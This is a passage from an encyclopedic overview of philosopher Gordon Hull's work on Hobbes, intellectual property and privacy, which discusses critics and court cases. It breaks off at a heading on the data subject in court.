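# Gordon Hull: career and philosophical work, from Hobbes to AI

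## Training, university career and work on Hobbes

Gordon Hull is a professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte (UNC Charlotte). He works on the history of political thought and on the law and ethics of technology, especially intellectual property, privacy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He also belongs to the university's public policy doctoral program and School of Data Science. He prefers "heretic materialists" such as Thomas Hobbes and Baruch Spinoza among early modern philosophers, and he draws on the theory of Michel Foucault, Gilles Deleuze and Antonio Negri. He has written two books, *Hobbes and the Making of Modern Political Thought* (2009) and a later one on intellectual property, and he contributes regularly to the philosophy blog New APPS.

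Hull's first article, "The Jewish Question Revisited", appeared in the journal *Philosophy and Social Criticism* in 1997. It examined ethnic nationalism through the work of Karl Marx and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. The title alludes to Marx's essay "On the Jewish Question", in which Marx argued that equal rights before the law do not by themselves make people free. Hull received his doctorate from Vanderbilt University in 2000 with a dissertation that PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists as "Hobbes, Marx, and the Foundations of Modern Political Thought". He published an article on Marx's reading of Spinoza the same year, followed by three papers on Hobbes between 2002 and 2006. The Hobbes papers led to his first book.

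He moved to Charlotte from Iowa State University in the fall of 2008. According to an early profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, he was then finishing the Hobbes manuscript and also writing on property theory and internet filters in libraries. Since the summer of 2013 he has directed the university's Center for Professional and Applied Ethics, which brings together faculty from across campus to work on ethical problems in the professions. *Faculty Associates* (2014), the center's roster from his first year, lists associates from seven colleges in four groups: business, engineering and information technology, healthcare and human services, and public policy and diversity. Each group helped put on events in its field.

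Hull writes regularly for *Mecklenburg Medicine*, the county medical society's newsletter, as part of his work at the center. He also created the Big Data Ethics course in UNC Charlotte's graduate data science program, and the university lists him as the course's teacher.

Much of Hull's vocabulary comes from Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher and historian who studied how institutions such as prisons and clinics shape the people inside them. For Foucault, a "subject" is the kind of person that laws, institutions and habits lead people to become. For example, a legislature that bans smoking in restaurants and fines offenders uses *juridical power*, which works through law and addresses people as bearers of rights and duties. A health ministry that tracks lung cancer rates and tries to lower them uses *biopower*, which manages and promotes the life and productivity of a population.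 The ministry sees a single smoker mainly as one case in a rate. (*Biopolitics* is the politics of this kind of power.) An employer that offers cheaper insurance to staff who quit invites them to treat their health as an investment. Hull, following Foucault, calls this *neoliberalism*, a way of governing that treats people as economic agents and social questions as market questions. A government may do all of this at once. In the book summaries on his UNC Charlotte page, Hull says he is interested in how different regimes of power imagine different kinds of subjects.

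### Geometry and the commonwealth

Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher now known mainly for his political thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*. He asked readers to imagine people with no common power over them. In this "state of nature" everyone has reason to fear everyone else, and the remedy is to agree to obey a sovereign, whose rule unites them in a commonwealth. Hobbes wanted to prove this with the certainty of geometry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* links this aim to the politics of his day, since he thought civil war came mainly from disagreement about who held ultimate authority, and that a proof would end that disagreement.

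Hull considers Hobbes the first modern political philosopher because Hobbes holds that thought constructs its objects. Others commonly give Hobbes that title for his social contract theory, but Hull treats the contract and the state of nature as parts of this larger idea. His reading builds on his 2004 chapter, *Hobbes and the Pre-modern Geometry of Modern Political Thought*, where he argues that nobody can properly understand the contract without understanding Hobbes's geometry.

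The argument begins from Hobbes's distinction between arts that allow proof and arts that do not, which he drew in the dedication of his *Six Lessons* (1656), a polemic against Oxford's professors of mathematics. An art allows proof when its practitioner makes its objects, because he then knows their causes and can work out the consequences. Hobbes used the circle as an example elsewhere. A person can draw one by fixing one end of a taut cord and carrying the other end round until it returns to its start. That person knows that every radius is equal because the cord kept its length. Someone who found a round figure could measure many radii without being sure that all of them were equal. Hobbes thought that politics allows proof as geometry does, since "we make the commonwealth ourselves". Physics does not, because human beings did not make natural bodies, so the physicist has to reason back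 from effects to possible causes.

Hull argues that this goes beyond certainty, because Hobbes, unlike the Greeks, thought that a demonstration creates the things it is about. Hull's best evidence is a passage from 1666 in which Hobbes discusses Euclid's definition of a point as that which has no part. Hobbes noticed that this could mean either that a point is *undivided*, in that nobody has yet cut it up, or that it is *indivisible*, in that nobody could. If it is indivisible, it cannot be a quantity, because every quantity can be divided. So Hobbes rewrote the definition to say that a point is divisible, but the geometer takes no account of its parts in a demonstration. On this view, a speck of ink becomes a point when a geometer decides to ignore its width.

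Hobbes treated human equality in much the same way. In *De Cive* (1642) he wrote that if men are equal by nature, we must recognize it, and if they are unequal, they will fight for power, so peace requires everyone to regard them as equal anyway. He therefore did not have to settle which is true. People differ in strength and wit, as specks of ink differ in width, but his science of politics starts by disregarding these differences. Hull calls this step methodological and thinks it explains how Hobbes could reject Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature. Hobbes first had to reject Aristotle's view that each subject allows only its own degree of precision, and demand geometrical precision in politics.

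Hobbes had the same worry about what counts as a unit in his long feud with John Wallis, who held the Savilian chair at Oxford and championed the new symbolic algebra. In algebra a number can stand for a length at one step and an area at the next. Hobbes thought this spoiled the calculation, because lines and surfaces are different kinds of quantity and cannot be compared by laying one against the other. He objected just as strongly to irrational numbers, such as the ratio between the side and the diagonal of a square. Wallis admitted that no "true" number expressed them but calculated with them anyway. In Hobbes's view, Wallis "mistook the study of symbols for the study of geometry".

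Hobbes lost this dispute badly. Mathematicians took up algebra, and his attempts to square the circle (to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle) convinced nobody. One correspondent begged him to stop publishing on the subject if he cared about his reputation. Hull accepts all of this, and finds it odd and interesting that such backward mathematics accompanied the first modern politics. The failures don't weaken Hull's argument, which is about what Hobbes took a science to be. Hobbes carried into politics the idea that one can calculate only with units of the same kind, so anyone who wants to reason about citizens must first establish a respect in which they are all the same.

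The comparison between circle and state is a weaker part of the argument. A single geometer draws a circle, but a commonwealth consists of people who keep choosing whether to obey. Many commonwealths also began in conquest. Hobbes replied that the conquered consent too, in exchange for their lives, but people's continuing obedience is harder to derive from a definition.

### Names and the sovereign

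For Hobbes, we use words to construct objects in thought. He was a nominalist. *Hobbes, Universal Names, and Nominalism* (Duncan, 2012) explains that, in his view, the only universal things are names, with no universal objects or ideas corresponding to them. On this view, there are many horses and there is the word "horse", but there is nothing further that all horses share in.

Chapter 4 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes's best-known book, connects this to geometry with an example. A man without language who studies a triangle with two right angles drawn beside it may discover that the triangle's three angles add up to the two right angles, but he has to start again with a triangle of a different shape. A man with words notices that the result depended only on the figure having straight sides and three angles, and that these were his only grounds for calling it a triangle. The name therefore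 lets him conclude that the same is true of every triangle.

Counting works similarly. Hobbes imagined a "natural fool" who hears a clock strike and can nod at each stroke, or say "one, one, one", but cannot tell the hour because he never learned the number words in order. Hull points out that picking out single things is a different operation from numbering them, which requires a system of signs.

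Hull (2006), in *Hobbes's Radical Nominalism*, explains what made Hobbes's nominalism radical by comparing him with two earlier critics of universals, the medieval Franciscan William of Ockham and René Descartes. Both denied that universals exist in the world, but they kept an intellect, distinct from the imagination, that could hold stable meanings before anyone speaks. Hobbes reduced the intellect entirely to imagination, which works with the fading images of things sensed. Hull concludes that, for Hobbes, people have no mental language beneath speech to keep its meanings stable. All thinking involves feeling and signs, and it depends on someone regulating the conventions that give signs their meaning, which is one of the commonwealth's central jobs.

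Like Hobbes, Wallis held that words get their meaning by convention, but he trusted common consent, as Hobbes did not, to keep those meanings stable. Hull had already touched on Hobbes's view of language in a 2002 article about *Leviathan* and the Book of Job. Sumpter's blog post *Thoughts generated by Gordon Hull's article on Hobbes' Leviathan* quotes a passage in which Hull places Job's complaints in the state of nature, where speech has no meaning because there is no sovereign to establish it.

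Critics have challenged this kind of reading since Hobbes's lifetime. Leibniz called Hobbes an ultranominalist. According to Duncan, Leibniz and others objected that, on Hobbes's view, people could not say the same thing in different languages. More recent objections draw on Hobbes's own texts. Kent State University's *Hobbes's Conceptualism* points to a passage in *De Corpore* (1655) where Hobbes describes "our simplest conceptions" as universals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only words are universal. *Reconsidering Hobbes's Conventionalism* (2009) defends the view that Hobbes grounded his conventions in experience that comes before language. Whiteside, in *Nominalism and Conceptualism in Hobbes's Political Theory*, thinks Hobbes held both theories and applied them throughout his politics. Nominalism helps to justify an arbitrary sovereign, while conceptualism lets Hobbes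 present that sovereign as rationally making rules that subjects can follow. On Whiteside's account, either theory alone contradicts important parts of Hobbes's project.

The triangle passage suggests that the critics are at least partly right. The man without language learns something about one triangle by thinking, so the claim that *all* thinking depends on conventional signs looks too strong. But Hull's political argument needs only the weaker claim that words like "just" and "mine" have no settled common meaning until someone has the authority to fix one, which Hobbes plainly believed.

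### Rival accounts of Hobbes's modernity

In a promotional endorsement on the World of Books page for Hull's *Hobbes and the Making of Modern Political Thought*, Richard A. Lee Jr. of DePaul University praised Hull for bringing method, logic, physics and geometry to bear on Hobbes's politics. Many interpreters would start elsewhere. Leo Strauss, in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1936), held that the foundation of Hobbes's politics was a moral contrast between vanity and the fear of violent death, which Hobbes had arrived at before he took up the methods of science. *Upon the earth there is not its like*, a dissertation on Hobbes as a natural law theorist, likewise traces his novelty chiefly to his doctrine of the human good.

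Others read *Leviathan* in light of the events of its time. Hoye (2024) opens his book on the work by setting it against the borough corporation, the self-governing English town. In *On J. Matthew Hoye*, a reply to commentators, he argues that many of the theoretical developments in *Leviathan* were responses to the particular threat of urban republicanism during the civil wars.

The dates of Hobbes's books suggest that Hull's and Hoye's accounts mostly fit together. According to Oakeshott's *Hobbes*, Hobbes completed *The Elements of Law* in 1640 and published *De Cive* in 1642 and *Leviathan* in 1651. The *Elements* already contains the remark, which Hull quotes, that founding a body politic by agreement is "like a creation out of nothing by human wit". Hobbes therefore had the idea of construction before the fighting started. Hull can explain something that stays constant across the books,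 while Hoye is better placed to explain what changed by 1651.

They disagree over Hull's stronger claim, that the contract makes no proper sense without the geometry. The dates give this claim less support. Hobbes's clearest statement that politics is provable because we make the commonwealth comes from 1656, five years after *Leviathan* and in the middle of his quarrel with Wallis, when he had good reason to tie his politics to his mathematics. *De Cive* shows that he hoped for a politics as certain as geometry much earlier. That is good evidence that geometry was his model, but weaker evidence that a reader who skips the geometry will misunderstand the contract.

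### Making citizens

*Building Better Citizens* (Hull, 2015) develops Hobbes's idea that, because people are not political by nature, a state has to produce the sort of people who can live in it. Hobbes rejected Aristotle's claim that man is a political animal and proposed instead a malleable psychology, in which passions and responses to outside objects drive what people do. Since people's surroundings then do a great deal to shape them, managing those surroundings becomes a central task of the state. This is also the closest thing to an answer on continuing obedience, which the sovereign can cultivate but cannot deduce.

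Hull is particularly interested in an obstacle he calls the "ontological illusion", the built-in human tendency to treat products of the imagination as things that exist. The main example is demons, which matter politically because Hobbes's commonwealth relies on the fear of death, and a person who fears invisible powers more than the sovereign may stop obeying. Hull reads the fourth part of *Leviathan*, on the "Kingdom of Darkness", as Hobbes's plan for dealing with this problem. He thinks Hobbes wrote it to convince elites that policy built on such illusions ends in disaster, and used thinly veiled references to witchcraft persecutions as an example. The complaint against Euclid is similar, since someone who thinks that points exist in nature also mistakes a product of thought for a thing.

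Teterin (2023), in *The linguistic aspect in the demonology of Thomas Hobbes*, summarizes Hull's 2015 article and objects that research of this kind overlooks language. He argues that belief in demons draws on metaphors that people take literally, and that Hobbes's remedy includes giving the sovereign a monopoly on metaphor. This is a fair addition to the article but a weaker objection to Hull's work as a whole, because Hull's 2006 paper had already treated control over meaning as a main function of the state.

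The 2009 book ends by presenting Hobbes as the first theorist of biopolitics. Hull reaches this conclusion through a debate about the "multitude", a term that Negri and other radical democrats use for a mass of different people who can act together without a sovereign to unify them. Hobbes is their opponent, since he thinks a multitude becomes one people only when it has a single representative. The Folger Shakespeare Library's catalog lists the last chapter as "From erasing nature to producing the multitude". The word "producing" reflects much of Hull's thesis, which is that Hobbes wants to manage and channel the productive energies of a population as well as forbid and punish, and that this is how biopower works.

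Foucault would have resisted the label. In his 1976 lectures he told his audience to study power outside the model of *Leviathan*, which he associated with law and sovereignty. Still, the text gives Hull some support, since chapter 30 proposes measures for managing a population. Hobbes wants the sovereign to put the able-bodied poor to work, encourage trades that employ them, and settle them in thinly peopled countries if their numbers keep growing. But he says little about birth rates or disease, and his sovereign mostly manages opinion and passion, so "first theorist" is generous. Counting populations came a little later, with William Petty, who founded what he called political arithmetic. Drawing on the historian Quentin Skinner, Hull names Petty among those whom Hobbes's pairing of geometry and politics seems to have influenced.

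## Intellectual property as a form of power, 2003–2020

Hull began publishing on intellectual property in 2003, six years before his Hobbes book came out. UNC Charlotte lists two articles from that year, on digital copyright and online speech, and a chapter on the scope of computer ethics. He also published papers on Hobbes in 2002 and 2004, so he was pursuing both interests at once.

Intellectual property (IP) includes copyrights, patents and trademarks. Copyright gives the creator of a book, song, film or other work control over copying it. In the United States, it usually lasts until 70 years after the creator's death. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years. According to *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (Park, Cook-Deegan and Rai, 2025), governments grant patents to encourage people to invent and to disclose their inventions.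 A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies where a product comes from, and the law stops competitors from using it in ways that would confuse buyers.

In *Digital copyright and the possibility of pure law* (2003), Hull asked what makes one thing a copy of another. Nobody had needed a theory of this before, because pirated copies looked worse than authorized ones. An unauthorized digital file looks exactly like an authorized one, so courts can no longer rely on visible differences. Hull suggested that the industry turned to digital rights management (DRM), the software locks on films, music and e-books, in response to this problem.

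According to PhilPeople's summary, Hull's article on online speech examined Metallica's lawsuit against the file-sharing service Napster, a pair of conflicting trademark cases about who owned a word on the internet, and "shrink-wrap" licenses, which a buyer accepts by opening a package or clicking a button. Software companies can use these licenses to forbid things that copyright law allows. Drawing on Marx and Foucault, Hull concluded that these developments pointed to a new form of disciplinary power, Foucault's term for power that trains people's habits.

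### Locke and wasted ideas

Hull's next major article on the subject, *Clearing the Rubbish*, dealt with a moral argument for strong IP rights. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) argued that people could come to own parts of a world God had given to everyone in common because they own their labor. A man who gathers apples from a common mixes his labor with them and so makes them his. Defenders of IP like this argument because a novel or an invention seems to owe even more to labor than a gathered apple does. Hull (2009) agrees that IP would be "an almost paradigmatic case of Lockean property" but disagrees with these defenders about what follows.

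Locke put conditions on what people may take. The best known requires them to leave "enough and as good" for others. Hughes, a legal scholar who wrote a classic 1988 study of Locke and IP, treats this as an equal opportunity provision. It rarely restricts authors, since someone who writes a song leaves plenty of others to write. Hull thinks scholars have neglected the other condition, which forbids waste. Locke allowed a person to own as much as he can use "before it spoils" and held that anything beyond this, such as apples left to rot in a barn, "belongs to others".

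Because ideas do not rot, Hull has to work out what it would mean to waste one. He starts from Locke's reason for forbidding waste, which is that God gave people the world to use to their "best advantage". Hull reads this as a duty to thrive as well as survive. Property is a legitimate means to that end because it leads to better use of resources. A farmer who encloses and works a field grows more than it would yield as common land, and so adds to what everyone has. Hull notes that Locke treated this as an empirical claim and was sure it was true.

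If that is why property is legitimate, a right that keeps a resource from being useful is no longer justified. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up. When an owner lets a book go out of print and won't let anyone else reprint it, readers lose the book, but the owner hasn't saved anything that copying would use up, as eating uses up an apple. Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable* reads Locke similarly, citing his remark that a laborer has "no Right, farther than his Use". Others may therefore use what he has made or enclosed if they don't interfere with his labor. Hull concludes that Locke's reasoning favors a "substantially limited" set of rights.

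An obvious objection is that unread copies are a waste only if the book would have existed anyway. If the author wrote it because she could charge for it, readers who cannot afford it have lost nothing they would otherwise have had. Hull's argument can still hold where a right does nothing to get works written, as when an owner suppresses a book or a legislature adds twenty years to the copyright of an author who is already dead. But it cannot settle how long the original term of copyright should be, because that depends on how authors respond to rewards. Hull himself argues only that people who want strong rights cannot use Locke to justify them. He sets aside whether Locke was right about property and whether IP is a good idea.

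### Merges's defense

The law professor Robert Merges made the fullest recent case on the other side. In *Justifying Intellectual Property*, Merges (2011) draws on Locke, Immanuel Kant and John Rawls to argue that IP rights are a fair reward for effort and contribute to a just distribution of resources, though he also wants limits on them. According to the copyright blog Copyhype (2013), Merges thinks that Locke's conditions strengthen the case for IP when properly applied. He and Hull therefore agree that Locke's conditions limit IP rights, but disagree about how far.

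In *Robert Merges* (2012), a review essay on the book, Hull explains why Merges turned to moral philosophy. The official basis of American IP law is utilitarian, since the Constitution refers to progress and incentives. But Hull thinks it is very difficult to tell whether the incentives outweigh the costs, and even harder to tell how much protection each kind of work needs. Merges had come to the same view and decided that utilitarian theory could not provide the justification lawyers relied on it for.

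A second difficulty is that whether someone follows Locke or the utilitarians seems to make little difference to the legal rules they support. Merges deals with this by adding "midlevel principles" between theory and policy. One is proportionality, the principle that an inventor's reward should not be out of proportion to the effort behind the invention. He uses these principles to discuss professional artists, digital property and patents on life-saving drugs.

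Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, attacked this approach in a 2015 article, "Faith-Based Intellectual Property". He argued that people who give up on evidence about incentives and turn to moral rights hold a position that evidence cannot test. The University of Akron's *In Defense of an Inclusive IP Conversation* (2017) sides with Merges, who replied that Lemley was the dogmatic one. Lemley's objection has some force even against the midlevel principles, because nobody can say that a reward is disproportionate without measuring it, but it doesn't make the evidence on incentives any clearer.

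### Three kinds of power

Cambridge University Press published Hull's second book, *The Biopolitics of Intellectual Property*, online in November 2019 and in print in January 2020, so citations give both years. In it, Hull asks what kind of power IP is and what that power does to people. Hull (2019), in *Introduction*, argues that the kind of power in IP rights is slowly changing, a different claim from the complaint many scholars had already made that these rights keep expanding.

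Hull opens with a lawsuit between two churches. The Worldwide Church of God owned the copyright in texts by its founder but had renounced the doctrines in them. A breakaway group, the Philadelphia Church of God, still believed those doctrines and printed one of the books for its members. A federal appeals court ruled against the breakaway group in 2000. The case is a clear example of the waste Hull had described in 2009, but here he uses it to show that copyright can affect people's religious lives.

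In the chapter *Theorizing Intellectual Property*, Hull describes three ways IP policy can work. In the *juridical* model, people are citizens with rights, and copying without permission wrongs the copyright's owner.

In *public biopower*, copyright is a way to make a whole population more learned and productive. The public benefits in a general way, and the main worry is monopoly. Thomas Macaulay, whom Hull discusses, famously expressed this worry in the House of Commons in 1841. He called copyright a monopoly and monopoly an evil that should not last a day longer than was necessary to pay authors.

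*Neoliberal biopower* also aims at a productive population, but it works on individuals. Under it, authors become investors and readers become customers. Hull, like Foucault, calls this kind of person *homo economicus*. He also writes of *homo scientificus*, and discusses the early history of radium and insulin. The Curies chose not to patent their method for isolating radium, and the discoverers of insulin sold their patent rights to the University of Toronto for a dollar each. Since Congress passed the Bayh–Dole Act in 1980, American universities have been able to own patents on federally funded research, so a scientist who makes a similar discovery now has good reason to ask what it could earn.

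Hull traces the neoliberal version to the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1967 that private property makes people take account of the effects of their own decisions. If anyone may hunt in a forest, no hunter has much reason to spare animals for next year, but an owner does. Other writers extended this reasoning from harms to benefits. On their view, if people enjoy a song without paying, its owner has failed to capture some of its value, and stronger rights would fix that. Macaulay, by contrast, thought copyrights should expire so that the public could enjoy old books freely.

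Hull argues that policy is moving towards this third model, though courts and social movements resist. Foster's *Patents, Biopolitics, and Feminisms* (2012) had already analyzed patents on breast cancer genes as neoliberal biopolitics. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Cultural Work, The Law and the Biopolitics of the Book* (2015) observed that IP scholars had applied biopolitics mostly to patents. Hull extends it to copyright and trademark.

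### Locked DVDs, a band's name and a gene

In *Copyright*, Hull examines the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works or to distribute tools for doing so. One of his examples is the region code on DVDs, which can prevent an American from playing a film at home that she bought in Paris, even though watching it infringes no copyright. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting or linking to a program that unlocked DVDs.

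Hull argues that digital locks train people to think of themselves as consumers of culture. Samuelson (2003) had reached much the same conclusion in *DRM {and, or, vs.} the Law*, writing that the main purpose of DRM was to change what consumers expect to be allowed to do. She is a legal scholar and did not rely on Foucault, so the observation doesn't depend on Hull's theory. The training also fails quite often. By 2009 the major record companies had let Apple sell songs without locks, and in 2015 the Librarian of Congress allowed farmers to bypass the locks on their own tractors to repair them.

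In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Lanham Act of 1946's ban on registering trademarks that "disparage" people violated the First Amendment. Conrad (2018) recounts that an examiner had used the ban to refuse the name of The Slants, an Asian-American dance-rock band, as a slur against Asians. The band said it was reclaiming the word.

In *Trademark*, Hull argues that the ruling transfers power to brand owners. A public agency could previously refuse to register an insulting name, but the ruling left that decision to the owner and the owner's customers. It also protected the Washington Redskins, a football team whose registrations the trademark office had canceled because the name insulted Native Americans. The team dropped the name in July 2020 after pressure from sponsors. That fits Hull's account well, since businesses settled a question that a public office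 had once decided. However, the Court reasoned entirely in terms of individual rights. A decision can evidently be juridical in its reasoning and neoliberal in its effects, which makes the trend harder to identify from the cases.

Hull finds the most resistance in patents. Myriad Genetics used its patents on the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 to keep rival laboratories out of the American testing market. Certain mutations in these genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Patents & Other IP*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013) that merely isolating a human gene does not make it patentable. The Court still allowed patents on complementary DNA, a laboratory-made version without the gene's non-coding parts.

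In *Patents* (2019), Hull considers how such tests affect the people who take them. A woman with a BRCA mutation may be healthy, but she now has a percentage risk of cancer to manage, much as an investor manages financial risk. Hull thinks gene patents encourage people to see their health this way. He mentions the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% and that she had had both breasts removed.

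The case supports this part of his argument least. Rival laboratories announced cheaper BRCA tests almost as soon as Myriad lost, so the ruling probably increased the number of people living with a risk score. Genetic testing seems to produce this kind of subject with or without patents.

Hull's evidence of resistance in other patent cases is better. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to buyers who agreed not to resell them, then tried to use its patents against a firm that refilled and resold the empty cartridges. According to Patent Docs' *Patent Exhaustion*, the Court held that a sale uses up all the patent rights in a product, whatever the contract says. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Court let the patent office keep reviewing and canceling patents it had already granted. In that case the justices did divide between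 Hull's public and juridical models. The majority called a patent a "public franchise", while the dissent thought that only a judge should be able to take one away.

### Incentives and the people they assume

In endorsements on Cambridge's page for the book, the sociologist William Davies called it a "groundbreaking genealogy", and the philosopher Ladelle McWhorter recommended it to anyone interested in biopolitics and American law. Neither endorsement addresses the economic defense of IP, the most serious rival to Hull's account.

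That defense rests on the fact that a new drug or film costs a great deal to make and very little to copy. If competitors could copy it at once, the price would fall to the cost of copying and the maker would not recover the original investment. Exclusive rights let the maker charge more for a while.

Hull replies that this theory treats all creation as a calculation about market rewards, and that a law built on it produces creators who calculate and shuts out others. He discusses Wikipedia and fan fiction, whose authors mostly write for free. His best evidence comes from hip-hop. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that musicians must license any sound recording they sample. Having to buy a license for every sample made albums that layered dozens of them too expensive to make legally, which changed which musicians could work.

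An economist can accept all of this. Some people create for free, and licensing can cost more than it is worth, but volunteers do not pay for clinical trials. Hull's public model also relies on incentives, since Macaulay wanted authors to earn money. The disagreement is about whether owners should capture as much of a work's value as possible or only enough to get it made, and Hull and many economists favor the second. Congress added twenty years to existing copyrights in 1998, and seventeen economists later told the Supreme Court that the extension made little sense as an incentive. They included Milton Friedman and Ronald Coase, who both appear in the history of Chicago economics in Hull's *The Biopolitics of Intellectual Property*. The Court upheld the extension anyway in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). This suggests that lobbying by copyright owners explains some of the expansion better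 than neoliberal theory does.

Hull's boldest claim about IP, made on his UNC Charlotte page, is that "the kind of subjects it imagines are the kinds of subjects we become". Statutes and court opinions are good evidence of how lawmakers imagine people, but weak evidence of what people become. Millions of people, for example, went on sharing music files while the law treated them as customers. Supporting Hull's claim would require comparing how people think about culture or health under stricter and looser IP rules.

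Hull is also wary of some forms of resistance. Indigenous and regional producers sometimes seek legal protection for a place name, as the makers of Parmigiano-Reggiano cheese have done, so that outsiders cannot sell imitations under it. He warns in *Trademark* that this can lock a group into a conservative, stereotyped picture of its own culture, often at the expense of its dissidents.

In *Conclusion* (2019), he similarly asks how far broader alternatives challenge the neoliberal model, though he says he wants to find the right questions more than to prescribe answers. His examples are "low-IP" zones, where people create with little legal protection, and Creative Commons licenses, which let authors give everyone permission to reuse a work on stated terms. Creative Commons makes sharing much easier, but it still relies on copyright and leaves the terms to the individual owner.

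## Privacy, personal data and machine learning, 2009–2023

In 2009 Hull published "Overblocking Autonomy", an article about internet filters in public libraries. According to PhilPeople, it discussed the Supreme Court's 2003 decision to uphold a law requiring libraries that take federal money for internet access to install filtering software. Hull later cited the article as an early statement of his thesis that information technology affects who people are as well as what they do, a thesis he went on to apply to privacy.

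### Facebook and the norms of a context

Hull wrote his first article about Facebook, "Contextual Gaps" (2011), with Heather Lipford and Celine Latulipe, who study human–computer interaction. They used the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as "contextual integrity". On her view, each social setting has norms about who may pass on what information, to whom and on what terms, and passing on information against those norms violates someone's privacy. For example, a patient may tell her doctor that she drinks too much, and the doctor may tell a specialist in confidence. But if the doctor tells her employer, he violates her privacy, even though she told him willingly.

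Offline, people usually know which setting they are in, but Facebook in its early years put a user's relatives, coworkers and old classmates into one list of "friends". *Special Reading #3* (2011), a student's summary of the article, mentions an earlier example of the same problem, the Washingtonienne blog. A Senate staff member described her affairs there, apparently for a few friends, until a gossip site linked to it.

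One of the two Facebook features the article examines is applications, which let outside companies offer games and quizzes on the site. A user who installed one gave the company her friends' information as well as her own, almost invisibly. Hull and his coauthors considered this a clear violation, and later events supported their view. In 2018 Facebook estimated that a personality quiz had given the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica data about up to 87 million people, though only about 270,000 had installed it.

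News Feed, which Facebook introduced in 2006, was a harder case. It showed users a running list of what their friends had just done on the site. Users could already find most of this on their friends' profiles, but many protested anyway. Mulligan and King (2012), in *Bridging the Gap Between Privacy and Design*, treat the complaints as a matter of "lateral privacy", which concerns what users learn about each other rather than what the company learns about them. Nissenbaum's theory explains the protests well, because it distinguishes a breakup that friends might notice in time from one that a website announces to all of them at once.

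However, users soon got used to News Feed, which exposes a difficulty in the theory. If privacy depends on existing norms, a company can break a norm until a new one replaces it. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Applying this test to News Feed requires deciding what friendship is for, a question on which Facebook had its own view.

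The three authors thought that Facebook's privacy problems came largely from its design and that a clearer interface could reduce them. On her university page, Heather Richter Lipford describes similar aims for her wider research on social networks, which tried to make users more aware of how sites share their information and give them more control over it. Hull was much less hopeful about control in his next paper on the subject.

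### Notice and consent

American privacy policy relies mainly on what the law professor Daniel Solove calls *privacy self-management*. A website gives notice of what it will do with personal data, and the user either consents or stays away. Its defenders assume that people's choices show how much they value their privacy. People say they value it a great deal but routinely trade personal data for small benefits, and some observers conclude that they don't really care. In *Successful failure* (2015), Hull rejects this conclusion, arguing that users cannot make the kind of choice the policy depends on.

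Users do not know what they are agreeing to, since nobody can tell in advance what a company will infer from their data. A Canadian retailer found that cardholders who bought felt pads to protect their floors were good credit risks. Researchers who studied Facebook "likes" in 2013 found that fans of the Hello Kitty brand tended to score lower on emotional stability. A user who liked the brand could hardly have consented to reveal this, because the correlation was unknown at the time.

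Users also have trouble acting on the preferences they do have. Hull cites an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every site a person visits would take about 244 hours a year. He cites a study of Facebook users at Columbia University, in which 94% were revealing something they wanted to hide and 85% were hiding something they wanted to share. Refusing to use the site was often impractical, since many students relied on it to keep up with their friends.

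Another problem would remain even if everyone had perfect control over their data. Hull draws on the law professor Scott Peppet, who calls it "unraveling". Suppose an insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it monitor them. The best drivers accept because they will save money. The next best then accept so that the insurer won't group them with the worst, and so on, until anyone who still refuses looks as if she has something to hide. Each driver chooses sensibly, but together they lose privacy that most may have wanted to keep.

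Many critics had already made points like these. Hull asks why a policy that fails so thoroughly survives, and he answers that it succeeds in shaping how users think about privacy. Websites repeatedly ask for consent, each time presenting privacy as something the user owns and can exchange. Default settings and the rewards of sharing encourage her to agree. Companies then cite her consent as proof of what she prefers, and other users see more sharing and take it as normal. She gradually learns to think of privacy as a personal commodity and to blame herself if she trades it badly. In this way, notice and consent produces the economic agent that Foucault describes in his account of neoliberalism.

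Hull draws here on the legal scholar Cohen (2013), who argues that the independent self of privacy theory "does not exist". In her view, people develop within their culture and relationships, and privacy gives them room to do so without companies and governments making them fixed and predictable.

Hull used the same form of argument in a 2018 article with the law professor Frank Pasquale on employee wellness programs, which push workers to exercise or stop smoking. Employers promote the programs as a way to save on health care, but Hull and Pasquale found that the evidence did not support this claim. They concluded that the programs mainly give employers more control over their workers. In 2019, Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker reported that a wellness program had no significant effect on health spending in a randomized trial at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club.

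One reply to *Successful failure* is that consent respects people's choices and that better design can fix its faults. Solove criticizes self-management but worries that the alternatives are paternalistic, since a rule against some use of data also binds people who would accept it. In *Facebook and User-Controlled Privacy*, Krone (2012) suggested that controls placed next to each piece of information could ideally vindicate notice and consent.

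In 2021, Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission, in one short prompt, before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. The design of consent evidently matters a great deal. The result also counts against Hull's claim about habit, because people who had clicked "accept" for years said no as soon as refusing took a single tap.

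But the prompt does not limit what a company infers from activity inside its own app, and it does not prevent unraveling. A driver who fully understands the insurer's offer still pays more if she declines it. Hull's case that consent underprotects privacy is therefore much stronger than his case that it changes how people see themselves. Some of his own examples count against the second claim, such as teenagers who deactivated their accounts whenever they thought adults might be looking. He reasonably treats these as resistance, but such persistent resistance suggests that consent has not much changed how these people see themselves.

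### The data subject in court

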